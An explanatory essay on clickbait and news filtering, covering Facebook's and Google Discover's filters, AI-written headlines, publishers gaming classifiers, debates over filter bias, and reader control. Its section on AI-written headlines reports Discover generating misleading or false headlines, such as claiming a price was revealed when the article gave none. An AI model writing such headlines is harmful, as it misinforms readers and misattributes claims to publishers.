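*News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined click-baiting as posting a headline that encourages people to click "without telling them much information about what they will see". That year, Facebook tried demoting posts that people clicked and quickly left. But a quick return is an ambiguous signal, because a resident who opens the pool story can learn the result of the vote in ten seconds and go back to the feed satisfied.

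*Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) said that Facebook's first attempt to reduce clickbait had helped, but that some pages still relied on it. The Jakarta Post (2016) thought the attempt hadn't worked as well as it should have. Facebook's second system looked for phrases common in clickbait. According to Poynter (2016), the company had categorized tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information and whether they exaggerated in a misleading way. The system also demoted sources that repeatedly posted clickbait.

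Penalising publishers that repeatedly use clickbait headlines deters them, but it also reduces the audience for their good articles and spares a respected newspaper that uses such headlines only occasionally. In 2017 Facebook began scoring individual posts as well, and treated withholding information and exaggerating as separate signals. Digiday noted that the 2016 change was aimed at content farms, while the new one could also affect bad headlines from premium publishers.

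### Google's February 2026 update

On 5 February 2026 Google announced an update to the systems that choose articles for Discover. According to Search Engine Land's *Google February 2026 Discover core update is now complete* (2026), it was the first update Google had announced for Discover alone. The update aimed to show more locally relevant content from websites in the user's country, reduce "sensational content and clickbait", and show more in-depth, original and timely content from sites with expertise in a subject. The rollout took until 27 February, according to Google's status page, *February 2026 Discover update* (2026). It covered English-language users in the United States, and Google said that other countries and languages would follow in the months ahead.

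Google revised its advice to publishers on the same day. Search Engine Roundtable's *February 2026 Google Discover Core Update Rolling Out* (2026) reprints the new wording. Google warns publishers against headlines that withhold crucial information, against exaggeration and, separately, against appealing to "morbid curiosity, titillation, or outrage". This advice combines several definitions of clickbait that researchers have used. A newspaper reporting a murder or a corrupt official could have trouble following the warning about outrage, since an accurate account may well cause it.

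PPC Land complained that Google gave no technical definition of clickbait, no examples of banned practices and no way to appeal. It contrasted "What happened next shocked everyone", which is obviously clickbait, with "Scientists discover unexpected solution to long-standing problem", which might or might not be. Google also didn't explain how it decides that content is locally relevant. It said its testing showed that people found Discover "more useful and worthwhile" after the update, but published no figures.

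NewzDash, which sells Discover monitoring tools, tried to measure the update's effects in *Google Discover Feb 2026 Core Update Scorecard* (Shehata, 2026). It compared the last week of January with 8–14 February, when the rollout was less than halfway through, and searched the 1,000 most visible articles in the US for obvious clickbait wording such as "shocking" and "you won't believe". The share of such headlines fell from 0.4% to 0.3%, or from about four headlines to three, while their share of total visibility rose from 0.19% to 0.40%. Shehata calls the reduction in clickbait "directional, not proven", but a difference of about one headline is weak evidence even of a direction.

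Shehata's better evidence comes from sites that used the same formula repeatedly. The motoring site Autoevolution had five articles in the top 1,000 before the update, all with nearly identical "dramatic reveal" headlines, and none afterwards. The number of different sites in the top 1,000 fell from 172 to 158.

DiscoverSnoop (2026), another tracker, waited until the rollout had finished and compared the number of articles each site had in the feed. The two trackers' results match for Yahoo but differ for several other sites.

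| Site | NewzDash, late January to mid-February | DiscoverSnoop, late January to early March |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 11 articles in the top 1,000, then 6 | 47% fewer articles |
| Geediting | A leading article fell from about 14th to 153rd | More than six times as many articles |
| Forbes | Visibility rose | 21% fewer articles |
| X | Visibility rose 38% | 22% fewer posts |

The dates and measures differ, which may explain much of the conflict. Yahoo's decline had begun in September 2025, according to DiscoverSnoop, and Shehata notes that the site regained most of its visibility around 14 February. Search Engine Journal's *Google Discover Update* (2026) adds that the Super Bowl and the Winter Olympics fell within NewzDash's second period and could have changed the feed by themselves. The war in Iran probably helped some publishers during DiscoverSnoop's second period.

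Local newspapers had mixed results. NewzDash found that the number of local articles in the top 100 rose from 10 to 16 in California but fell from 16 to 14 in New York. DiscoverSnoop found that Syracuse.com kept much of its audience in New York State but lost it in Florida and California. RebelMouse's *Winners and Losers of the 2026 Google Discover Algorithm Update* (2026), which covers sites that use the company's publishing software, found that local news gained while viral content stayed flat or fell. It also found that sites specialising in technology, music or film lost heavily, which is surprising because Google said it aimed to reward expertise. The Courier might therefore have gained readers in Millbrook and lost former residents who had moved away.

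None of these figures can separate the effect of the clickbait rule from the effects of the other two. The trackers also counted articles and clicks but didn't have anyone read the articles that disappeared, so they can't estimate how many were good.

According to Schwartz's account of the December slides, Discover's eligibility check tests low-quality pages for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and excludes those that fail instead of moving them down the feed.

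### Headlines written by AI

Rewriting a headline is meant to remove the clickbait while keeping the article. In 2023, Artifact, a news app from the founders of Instagram, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to replace clickbait headlines with plainer ones, but only after a reader had flagged them. Yahoo bought Artifact in 2024 and built a new version of the Yahoo News app on its technology.

In a test in late 2025, Google Discover put very short AI-written headlines on articles, and some of the headlines were wrong.

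| What the publisher's headline told readers | AI-written headline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Valve's Steam Machine won't have a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The article doesn't give the price |
| A 25W Qi2 wireless charger isn't worth buying for its speed, so the slower model will do | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | The claim is false |
| One AMD graphics card outsold Nvidia's whole RTX 50 range at a German shop | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One shop's sales become a general victory |

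The Decoder observed that such headlines break Google's own rules for Discover. The first is clickbait by most definitions, since it leads readers to expect a fact that the article doesn't contain, which the publisher's original headline didn't do.

In January 2026 Google made AI-written headlines a permanent feature. Its statement, printed in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* (2026), describes each one as the title of an overview that draws on several sites, "not a rewrite of an individual article headline". But the card can easily give readers a different impression, because it shows a picture from the first outlet listed and tapping the picture opens that outlet's article, as Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains. Readers have to tap "See more" to find the notice that AI wrote the text. A reader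 could easily blame Tom's Hardware for "Free GPU & Amazon Scams", a title that appeared on its story about a shopper who cancelled an order and received the graphics card anyway, though the story didn't mention any scam.

Journalists were looking for bad examples, so the ones they found don't give an error rate. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. Google defends the feature by saying it "performs well for user satisfaction", but satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who reads only the headline can't tell that it is false.

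Google has continued to replace publishers' wording. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that Discover appeared to be grouping publishers that covered related stories under a prominent AI summary. CJR describes a small experiment in Google Search that replaced The Verge's joking headline, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", with the less informative "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google said it had no plans to extend that experiment.

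### How publishers adapt

Publishers change their headlines once they learn or guess what a filter penalises. Many newsrooms employ search editors whose job includes fitting headlines to Google's guidelines. The Courier's editor might write "Council votes to close Millbrook pool", which gives readers the missing fact and should get a lower score.

A publisher could instead change only the features that the classifier detects. A site can avoid the phrase "you won't believe" and still withhold just as much information in calmer language. Nieman Lab described clickbait as a result of publishers gaming Facebook's algorithms, and publishers could game a filter too.

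This kind of adaptation makes the classifier less accurate even though the software hasn't changed. In the example of 1,000 articles, the filter removed 90 pieces of clickbait and 45 good articles. Suppose publishers disguise half of those 90 headlines well enough to pass. The filter now removes 45 pieces of clickbait and the same 45 good articles. The share of its exclusions that are mistakes rises from a third to half, and the number of clickbait pieces that get through rises from 10 to 55. The F1 score on the original test set would still be excellent, because nobody has rewritten the headlines in it.

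The company can collect new labels and retrain the classifier, but publishers can then adapt again. Language models make adapting easier. A publisher with access to a similar classifier could generate 20 versions of a headline and publish the one that scores lowest.

Secrecy slows this down, which is one reason for Google not to publish a list of forbidden phrases or a threshold. But it also means an honest editor has to guess what the rules are. To be safe, the Courier might drop every question and every "you" from its headlines, even where the headline was clear.

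After the February update, Shehata advised publishers that they could still write compelling headlines, but that repeating a "mystery click" template had become riskier. Autoevolution's disappearance supports this. But in DiscoverSnoop's data, Geediting rose from 20th to third among all sites in the feed, even though more than three-quarters of its headlines began with "Psychology says".

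## When unequal exclusion is bias

Publishers who lose readers because of a filter sometimes conclude that it is biased against outlets like theirs, such as conservative sites, small-town papers or minority-language newspapers. Their evidence is usually a count showing that the filter excludes more of their articles than of other publishers' articles. But "biased" can mean that the filter excludes a group's articles more often than other articles, that it excludes the group's good articles more often, or that the benchmark itself is slanted against the group. Counts of exclusions, or of how many stories Apple News takes from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, can support only the first claim.

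### Equal error rates, unequal exclusions

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 articles from each of two groups of outlets, and again catches 90% of bad articles and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| | Bad articles | Bad articles excluded | Good articles excluded | Share of all articles excluded | Share of good articles excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 5% |
| Group B, if it publishes more bad articles | 300 | 270 | 35 | 30.5% | 5% |
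| Group B, if the classifier wrongly flags 15% of its good articles | 100 | 90 | 135 | 22.5% | 15% |

If 30% of group B's articles are bad, the filter excludes group B's articles more than twice as often as group A's. But a good article has the same 5% chance of exclusion whichever group published it.

If both groups publish equally good work but the classifier wrongly flags 15% of group B's good articles, the filter excludes 22.5% of group B's output. That is less than 30.5%, but group B now has reason to complain, because its good articles are three times as likely to be excluded as group A's. The size of the gap in total exclusions is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter is unfair.

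Now suppose group B publishes 100 bad articles, but the raters also mark 200 of its good ones as bad because they dislike its style. A classifier trained on their labels excludes 90% of those 300 articles and 5% of the other 700, or 305 in all. If it excludes the good and bad articles among the 300 at the same rate, it excludes 215 of the group's 900 good articles, or 24%. Yet every figure the company can calculate from these labels is the same as if group B had published 300 bad articles, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem.

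Accurate statistics can also lead to unequal error rates. Suppose again that 10% of group A's articles and 30% of group B's are bad, and that a certain style of headline is six times as common on bad articles as on good ones. A filter that takes the outlet into account will give an article with that headline a 40% chance of being bad if it comes from group A and 72% if it comes from group B. If the filter excludes articles above 60%, it will exclude only the ones from group B. Both probabilities are correct, but careful reporters in group B have good articles excluded because of what other outlets in their group publish.

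Source ratings have this effect by design. Language models also show a gap in error rates. Loru and colleagues found that the models rated reliable right-leaning outlets more harshly than other reliable outlets.

### Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election

The clearest evidence that a politically neutral rule can have unequal results concerns accounts on Twitter, now X, rather than articles in a news filter. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) describes a study of 9,000 people who posted in October 2020 about the American presidential election, half using the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

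Mosleh and four colleagues also looked at the news these people had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness. By their ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. A rule that suspended people for sharing such links, regardless of their politics, would therefore have affected the Trump group much more.

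Since fact-checkers may lean left, the team repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the fourfold gap remained. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers took part, the result held even when only Republicans judged the quality of the news. This is strong evidence that liberal raters didn't cause the gap. The pattern also extends beyond one election and one country. Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation, news consumption and content moderation* notes that in a survey covering 16 countries, conservatives shared more false claims about Covid-19 than liberals did.

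These findings don't show that Twitter was fair. The study didn't count wrongful suspensions, and Twitter may have suspended many of these accounts for reasons unrelated to news. Mosleh's team concludes only that unequal totals are not evidence of bias in either direction, and doesn't rule bias out. Comparing suspension rates among Trump and Biden supporters who had shared equally reliable news would give better evidence. If Twitter had suspended the Trump supporters more often, they would have had a grievance like group B's in the last row of the table.

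### Whether the benchmark is slanted

A critic can reply that the benchmark may still be slanted. The libertarian magazine Reason expected its readers to object to the word "misinformation" as soon as they heard about the study. The objection has better grounds than the politics of fact-checkers. Even fair ratings would give a slanted total if the list of 60 sites included many low-quality right-wing sites and few low-quality left-wing ones. The study also judged links by outlet, so an accurate report from a badly rated site counted against the person who shared it. The public's distrust of unfamiliar outlets also lowers the ratings of small sites, whatever they print.

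Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes as a benchmark instead of a list of outlets. Users of Community Notes can propose a note on a post they consider misleading. The note is rated "helpful", and appears under the post, only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This rule filters out a lot of partisan sniping. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, for example, and only 13 were rated "helpful".

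Renault and colleagues studied 218,382 notes proposed in English on X between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the gap does not seem to arise from X having more Republicans. The Republican share also rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones, although the requirement for agreement across the political divide should have reduced it if the gap arose because Democrats write most of the notes.

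This is good evidence from a very different benchmark. But Community Notes can miss a falsehood that one side firmly believes, because that side won't approve the note. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites research finding that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and that raters disproportionately flag the other party's posts as misleading. If Republicans were more willing than Democrats to approve corrections to their own side, the figures could look much as they would if Republicans posted more falsehoods.

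When the standard is accuracy, researchers could determine whether unequal exclusion is bias by comparing the claims in each group's articles with records such as council minutes and court judgments. They would do this without knowing which outlet had published the articles. If 30% of group B's articles contained false claims and 10% of group A's did, the unequal exclusions would have an explanation other than bias.

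Public records can't show whether a headline is too emotional or a style too informal. The most useful test of such standards is to have members of the complaining group rate the same articles. If the gap disappears, the choice of raters caused it, and the company has to explain why it prefers its own raters. If the gap remains, as it did with the Republican raters, the complaint is much weaker. Researchers could also write the same report in two styles or dialects and see whether the score changes.

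### A filter that preferred wealthy schools

Most of the evidence on class and region comes from filters that select text for training language models. The standard example is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI took pages from Common Crawl, a vast archive of the web, and used a classifier to discard many that it scored as low quality. The classifier filtered training text, not news for readers, but its design resembles that of a quality classifier in a news filter.

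In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's published description. They trained it to distinguish a "high-quality" collection of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. The score from this type of filter measures how likely the classifier is to identify a text as part of the chosen collection (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025), so whoever chooses the collection sets the quality standard.

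To find out whose writing the classifier scored higher, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published by 1,410 American high school newspapers between 2010 and 2019. They matched each school to official data about it, its ZIP code and its county, and estimated the effect of each factor on a school's average score while holding the others constant. The final analysis covered 968 schools.

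| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| County population 14 percentage points more urban | 1 point higher |
| 17 percentage points more adults with degrees | 1 point higher |
| Local homes worth twice as much | 1 point higher |
| Four times as many students | 1 point higher |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points higher |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county and an area where 60% of adults have degrees, and another is in a fully rural county and an area where 20% do. If the first school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, its estimated average score is about 12 points higher. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. When the researchers added the county's Republican vote share, more Republican counties had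 lower scores, and the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant. These characteristics overlap too much for the study to separate them reliably.

An article's subject could matter far more than its school. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

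The study shows that the classifier gave some groups lower scores, but not that it underrated their good articles, because nobody graded the articles. Schools with more money may simply produce better newspapers. However, Gururangan and colleagues also found that the classifier's scores agreed poorly with other people's judgments of quality. Scores for 9,900 articles from news sources rated high for factual reliability did not differ significantly from scores for 7,700 articles from sources rated low (p = 0.085). With so many articles, even a small difference would probably have shown up. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended much more on which question the candidate answered. The classifier also scored prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

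A news filter that used this standard would probably reduce rural newspapers' audiences without protecting anyone from false reports. The standard may still have suited OpenAI's purpose, since a developer might want a language model to learn from text that resembles an encyclopedia.

### Later studies of training-text filters

The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the finding that such filters favour wealthy, educated and urban areas. But later studies haven't found that filters consistently favour whoever has more money or status.

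*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had created them and where. The researchers then ran one page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English text. Most of the quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but a country's filter scores had no significant relationship to its GDP. Organisations did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they can afford editors. One rule-based filter removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'.

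The filters, especially the language filters, were more likely to remove Asian websites. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but contained many local names, and others mixed English with another language. A news filter that sorted articles by language could make the same mistake and drop a bilingual local newspaper before its quality was assessed.

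Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in it than texts in the English associated with white Americans. However, the researchers chose the texts using software, selecting those it rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. When three native speakers checked texts the software had found in another collection, they saw identifiable features of the language in fewer than a third of those above the 80% mark. Many of the texts it had wrongly picked out were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter should probably remove. The filters may well penalise the dialect, but the count of 13 out of 16 doesn't measure how strongly.

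*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that multilingual classifiers derived from English ones matched those built for many languages from the start, without favouring English. It also reports that scores shifted for languages absent from the training data. A company that filtered news with one threshold for every language would then be stricter in some languages than in others. If good articles in another language scored 0.1 higher for clickbait than equally good English ones, a threshold of 0.7 in that language would be as strict as a threshold of 0.6 in English.

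The language model a classifier is built on may also affect its scores. In *Geopolitical Parallax*, Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the same 658 human-rated news articles, using Chinese models to represent the text in some and Western models in others. For passages about Palestine, the average probability of "subjective" was 11 percentage points higher with the Western models. However, a small language model wrote all the passages for the experiment, many of them deliberately slanted, so the result may not apply to real journalism. Yavuz and colleagues also compared Chinese models' scores for passages about the United States with Western models' scores for passages about China. Both the models and the passages differed, so that comparison can't separate bias from a difference in the writing.

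### Local and non-Western outlets

Studies of news products have mostly counted which outlets get cited. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that every language model it tested gave local users a smaller share of news from their own country than the average search engine did. Supply may be part of the explanation, since countries with more registered websites generally had a higher share of domestic news.

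Language also matters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) followed six models for 14 days in six regions. For questions in Hindi, the models cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. For questions in Russian, the English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, while the most-cited Russian-language outlet, rbc.ru, received 2.2%. A reader who asks in Hindi about a local event may therefore get an answer based on English reports, whose figures and quotations can differ from those in the original reporting.

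AI systems cite few outlets, which also limits a local newspaper's chances of being cited. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared five AI systems' citations with website traffic. In 67% to 86% of countries, depending on the system, citations were concentrated on fewer outlets than traffic was. Some of this is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources, and the questions were in English. Concentration also predates chatbots. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ordinary search engines drew most of their news from relatively few popular outlets.

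These counts are relevant to the first claim about bias, that a system leaves out one group's articles more often. They don't show how many of the missing articles were good, or whether the system rejected them, failed to find them or had no permission to use them.

A larger share of domestic sources isn't always an improvement, either. In a smaller set of conversations from 16 countries, Carragher found that when people asked in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own media for questions in the national language and 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. A company that corrected for English dominance by favouring local-language outlets could send more readers to state-controlled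 media.

Researchers don't appear to have published false-exclusion rates for local, minority-language or non-Western outlets in any working news filter. So the Millbrook Courier can't learn from published research how many of its good articles a filter is likely to exclude, or whether a national newspaper loses fewer.

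## Clicks, considered wishes and reader control

A company that doubts its raters, annotators and language models can let each reader set the standard. But readers' clicks can conflict with their considered preferences, meaning what they say on reflection they want to read. For example, someone who opens four stories about an actor's divorce and then wishes they hadn't has given the filter reasons both to show more such stories and to show fewer.

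The argument for filtering on the reader's behalf goes like this:

1. Readers often click on things they later regret.
2. When a reader's considered preferences conflict with their clicks, the considered preferences have more authority.
3. A filter that removes what the reader would regret therefore serves the reader, even if they would have clicked on it.

This argument rests on autonomy, a person's ability to live by their own values, and doesn't depend on any view about good journalism. It could justify hiding clickbait from someone who wants to stop reading it, but not from someone who enjoys it and doesn't regret reading it.

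### How clicks can mislead

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, although the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

Their model splits each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 carries straight on to the next one. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. If system 1 isn't tempted, system 2 decides whether to stay. There is a probability q after each item that system 2 still wants more. Until system 2 has had enough, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been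 doing. On average,

items read per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those they read after they wanted to stop. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps the person away altogether.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and a news app tries several changes to its feed.

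| Feed | q | p | Articles per visit | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting articles | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More tempting headlines | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Still more tempting headlines | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that only counts articles can't tell the second feed from the third. With the fourth, a visit would last eight articles and leave the reader worse off than not visiting, so the reader would quit. The company would see reading rise steadily and then stop. In this example, the feed that maximises reading leaves the reader with no benefit.

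The company in the model wants to make users happy but mistakenly treats time spent as a measure of happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in that re-ranked content for the user's own good would make the same mistake if it could learn only from the user's behaviour. A reader who switches to an independent news filter therefore gains little in this respect if that filter also learns from clicks.

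Showing more headlines also raises the chance that one of them tempts system 1. In a version of the model where users pick from several previews, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^d, where p is the chance that any one preview is tempting and d is the number of previews. If p is 10%, the chance is 27% with three previews and 65% with ten. A shorter list could reduce regretted reading without anyone judging an article's quality, though it would also give the reader less choice.

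The model shows that clicks can mislead, but not how often they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

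Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. So the first premise seems right about political posts, but a company couldn't assume that most of what people click on is unwelcome. The survey asked about tweets rather than news articles, and about what people wanted to see, which isn't quite the same as what they regretted.

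### When a taste looks like a mistake

Kleinberg and colleagues assume the second premise without defending it, treating the long-run self's preferences as the person's real ones. One decent reason to do so is that a reader looking back knows what the article was like, which they didn't know when they clicked. Another is that people try to restrain their impulses, for example by deleting an app, but rarely try to stop themselves from reflecting.

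But what people say they want on reflection can also be unreliable. Someone may say in a survey that they want more foreign news because it sounds respectable, then read about football every evening and enjoy it. Their answer expresses an ideal or politeness, and a filter that enforced it would make their evenings worse. A stated preference deserves more weight when it comes from experience, as when a reader regrets opening fifty celebrity quizzes.

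A company's staff may also consider gossip worthless and wrongly conclude that anyone who reads it has lost control, when some readers simply like it. In the model, tempting content can also be more enjoyable on reflection, so removing it can leave readers worse off. Suppose the value of each article in the original feed rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p. The reader's benefit is then highest, at 4.0, when p is about 0.55. A filter that removed all temptation would reduce it to 2.5.

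People also differ in what they regret. If 70% of readers regret celebrity quizzes and 30% enjoy them, a default filter that hides quizzes helps the majority but also hides them from a minority who don't regret them. A filter that readers choose for themselves can avoid this by using each reader's own regrets, but a default for new users has to rely on averages.

### What readers chose in TailorMadeTimes

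For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a phone app called TailorMadeTimes to find out what people choose when they know what they will get. The app used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to rewrite each Associated Press story in several versions with the same core facts. Some users could use sliders to make the news more entertaining, more positive, more negative or less complex. Half of these users could also choose a liberal or conservative version, and the other half could choose "Facts Only", described in the app as less opinionated. The sliders changed how stories were written but not which stories appeared.

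Of the 17,854 Americans who completed the first survey, 3,478 downloaded the app. Just under 1,500 got the sliders. The rest formed a control group. Each person in it received one unlabeled version, chosen at random, and didn't know that other versions existed. For ten days, everyone earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles. They could then keep using the app for another ten days without pay.

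People in the group with political versions spent 37% of their time on the regular version, the default. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% on the conservative one. Hardly anyone used the political versions to see how the other side might tell a story. Voters and non-voters differed more than the two parties did.

| Version | Voters' time | Non-voters' time |
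|---|---|---|
| Regular | 38% | 29% |
| Liberal or conservative | 27% | 8% |
| Entertaining | 13% | 25% |
| Less complex | 11% | 23% |

People who follow politics closely could therefore misjudge what non-voters want when they design a filter, even if they carefully consult one another's considered preferences.

In the other group, people spent 46% of their time on Facts Only and 18% on the regular version, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The label may account for some of this popularity, since few people would say they don't want the facts. When human raters compared Facts Only articles with regular ones, only about 70% could tell which was which, compared with 50% by guessing. But the control group offers some evidence of a real preference. After the payments stopped, Facts Only accounted for 21% of reading time among people given one of six versions without a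 label, compared with 17% for an equal share.

The results for negative news support the first premise. People with sliders spent about 2% of their time on the more negative version. Some people in the control group received that version without knowing it. They read it about as much as others read theirs but were less satisfied with their news. A company that treated their reading time as a sign of approval would have been wrong.

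Chopra and colleagues call the difference between the two groups a "customization wedge" and conclude that people without sliders often read news that doesn't match their preferences. The problem may be smaller than the wedge suggests. A reader who slightly prefers Facts Only will choose it nearly every time, but might read another version for almost as long, since both report the same events.

Satisfaction is a better measure of the sliders' value. The sliders raised satisfaction by 0.19 of a standard deviation in the group with Facts Only and by 0.09 in the group with political versions. However, people in the control group who had received the regular, less complex or Facts Only version were about as satisfied as people with sliders. A plain default may therefore provide much of the benefit of giving readers control. It also saves them effort, since people with sliders found the app more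 complicated and mostly stopped adjusting it after a few tries.

The sliders had no measurable effect on political polarisation or knowledge of the news. In a separate experiment with 5,005 people, mentioning the sliders raised the share who downloaded the app from 6.8% to 9.6%, so most people didn't download it either way. TailorMadeTimes is good evidence about how people want a story told, but it can't show which stories they would be glad to have a filter remove.

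### Acting on a reader's behalf

Even if the first two premises are true, the company still has to work out which articles a particular reader would regret. Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom observe stated preferences, because few people answer surveys or press buttons such as "do not recommend". The company therefore ends up guessing from the reader's clicks or from what other people said.

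The company could guess better by collecting small amounts of the right data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with how much they actually spend. In the example above, readers of the feed with more tempting headlines would say they wanted to read five articles but would have read seven. The company could also suggest a break and see how many people leave. Readers who are still interested will carry on, while those reading on impulse have a chance to stop. Another check is whether fewer people visit when visits are longer.

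When a reader switches on a filter called "hide clickbait", the company doesn't have to guess whether the reader wants less clickbait, but it still has to decide whether a headline like "Council decides future of Millbrook pool" counts. If the filter is on by default, the company also has to guess whether the reader wants less clickbait.

A second objection is that nobody can consent to an exclusion they can't see. Showing the Millbrook resident every excluded headline for approval would defeat the purpose of the filter, but people often consent to a rule without approving each use of it. Someone who asks an assistant to throw away junk mail has agreed to lose letters without seeing them. For this agreement to mean much, they need to know roughly what the assistant considers junk and be able to look in the bin.

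A reader has in this sense agreed to lose the Courier's pool headline if they turned on a setting described as "hide headlines that leave out the main fact", with a list of what it has hidden, but not if they just opened Google Discover for the first time and scrolled. A company can fairly reply that every feed needs some default, and that showing the newest articles first is also a choice. This justifies having a default, but not hiding how it works. It is also a reason for a default filter to label articles rather than exclude them, because readers can ignore a label they disagree with.

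The last objection is that readers who never have to judge a headline will get worse at it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. TailorMadeTimes doesn't show whether news filters have this effect, because it tested what people remembered from the news, not how well they could spot a misleading headline. Readers have always left most of the judging to editors. Still, the objection is stronger against a hidden default than against a filter the reader has chosen. Choosing a filter takes some thought about what is worth reading, and a filter that shows the reasons for its selections lets the reader practise disagreeing with them.

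### Blocking outlets and words

The simplest controls remove whatever contains a certain word or comes from a certain outlet. Android Authority reports that Kagi News readers can enter their own keywords or use ready-made filters, and choose how the app obscures matching stories. Its reviewer gives the example of filtering out stories about the football World Cup. Discover users can tell Google not to show them a particular site.

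Blocks are easy to understand, and the reader knows who set them. But a word block acts on subjects, while most complaints about quality concern how a story is told. A list of words won't catch headlines that withhold information, because a headline can do that in any words. Word blocks also filter subjects crudely. A Millbrook resident who blocked "pool" because they were tired of billiards would miss the closure of the swimming pool, and would still see billiards stories that used the word "snooker".

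A reader who blocks an outlet is rating it as a source, but only for themselves. The block is as blunt as a rating firm's cutoff, and it can't bring back anything the company has already excluded. There don't appear to be public figures for how many Kagi or Google users set these blocks.

### Google's Preferred Sources

Google lets readers add news sources as well as remove them. In August 2025, it announced that people in the United States and India could pick favourite sites to see more of in Top Stories, the block of news articles in its search results (Osborn, 2025, *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*). Google later extended the feature, Preferred Sources, to all the languages its search engine supports. In May 2026, it began marking links to chosen sites in its AI-written answers (Google, *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*). On 1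 December, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* that Google was combining these choices with the sites people follow in Discover, under the name Favorites.

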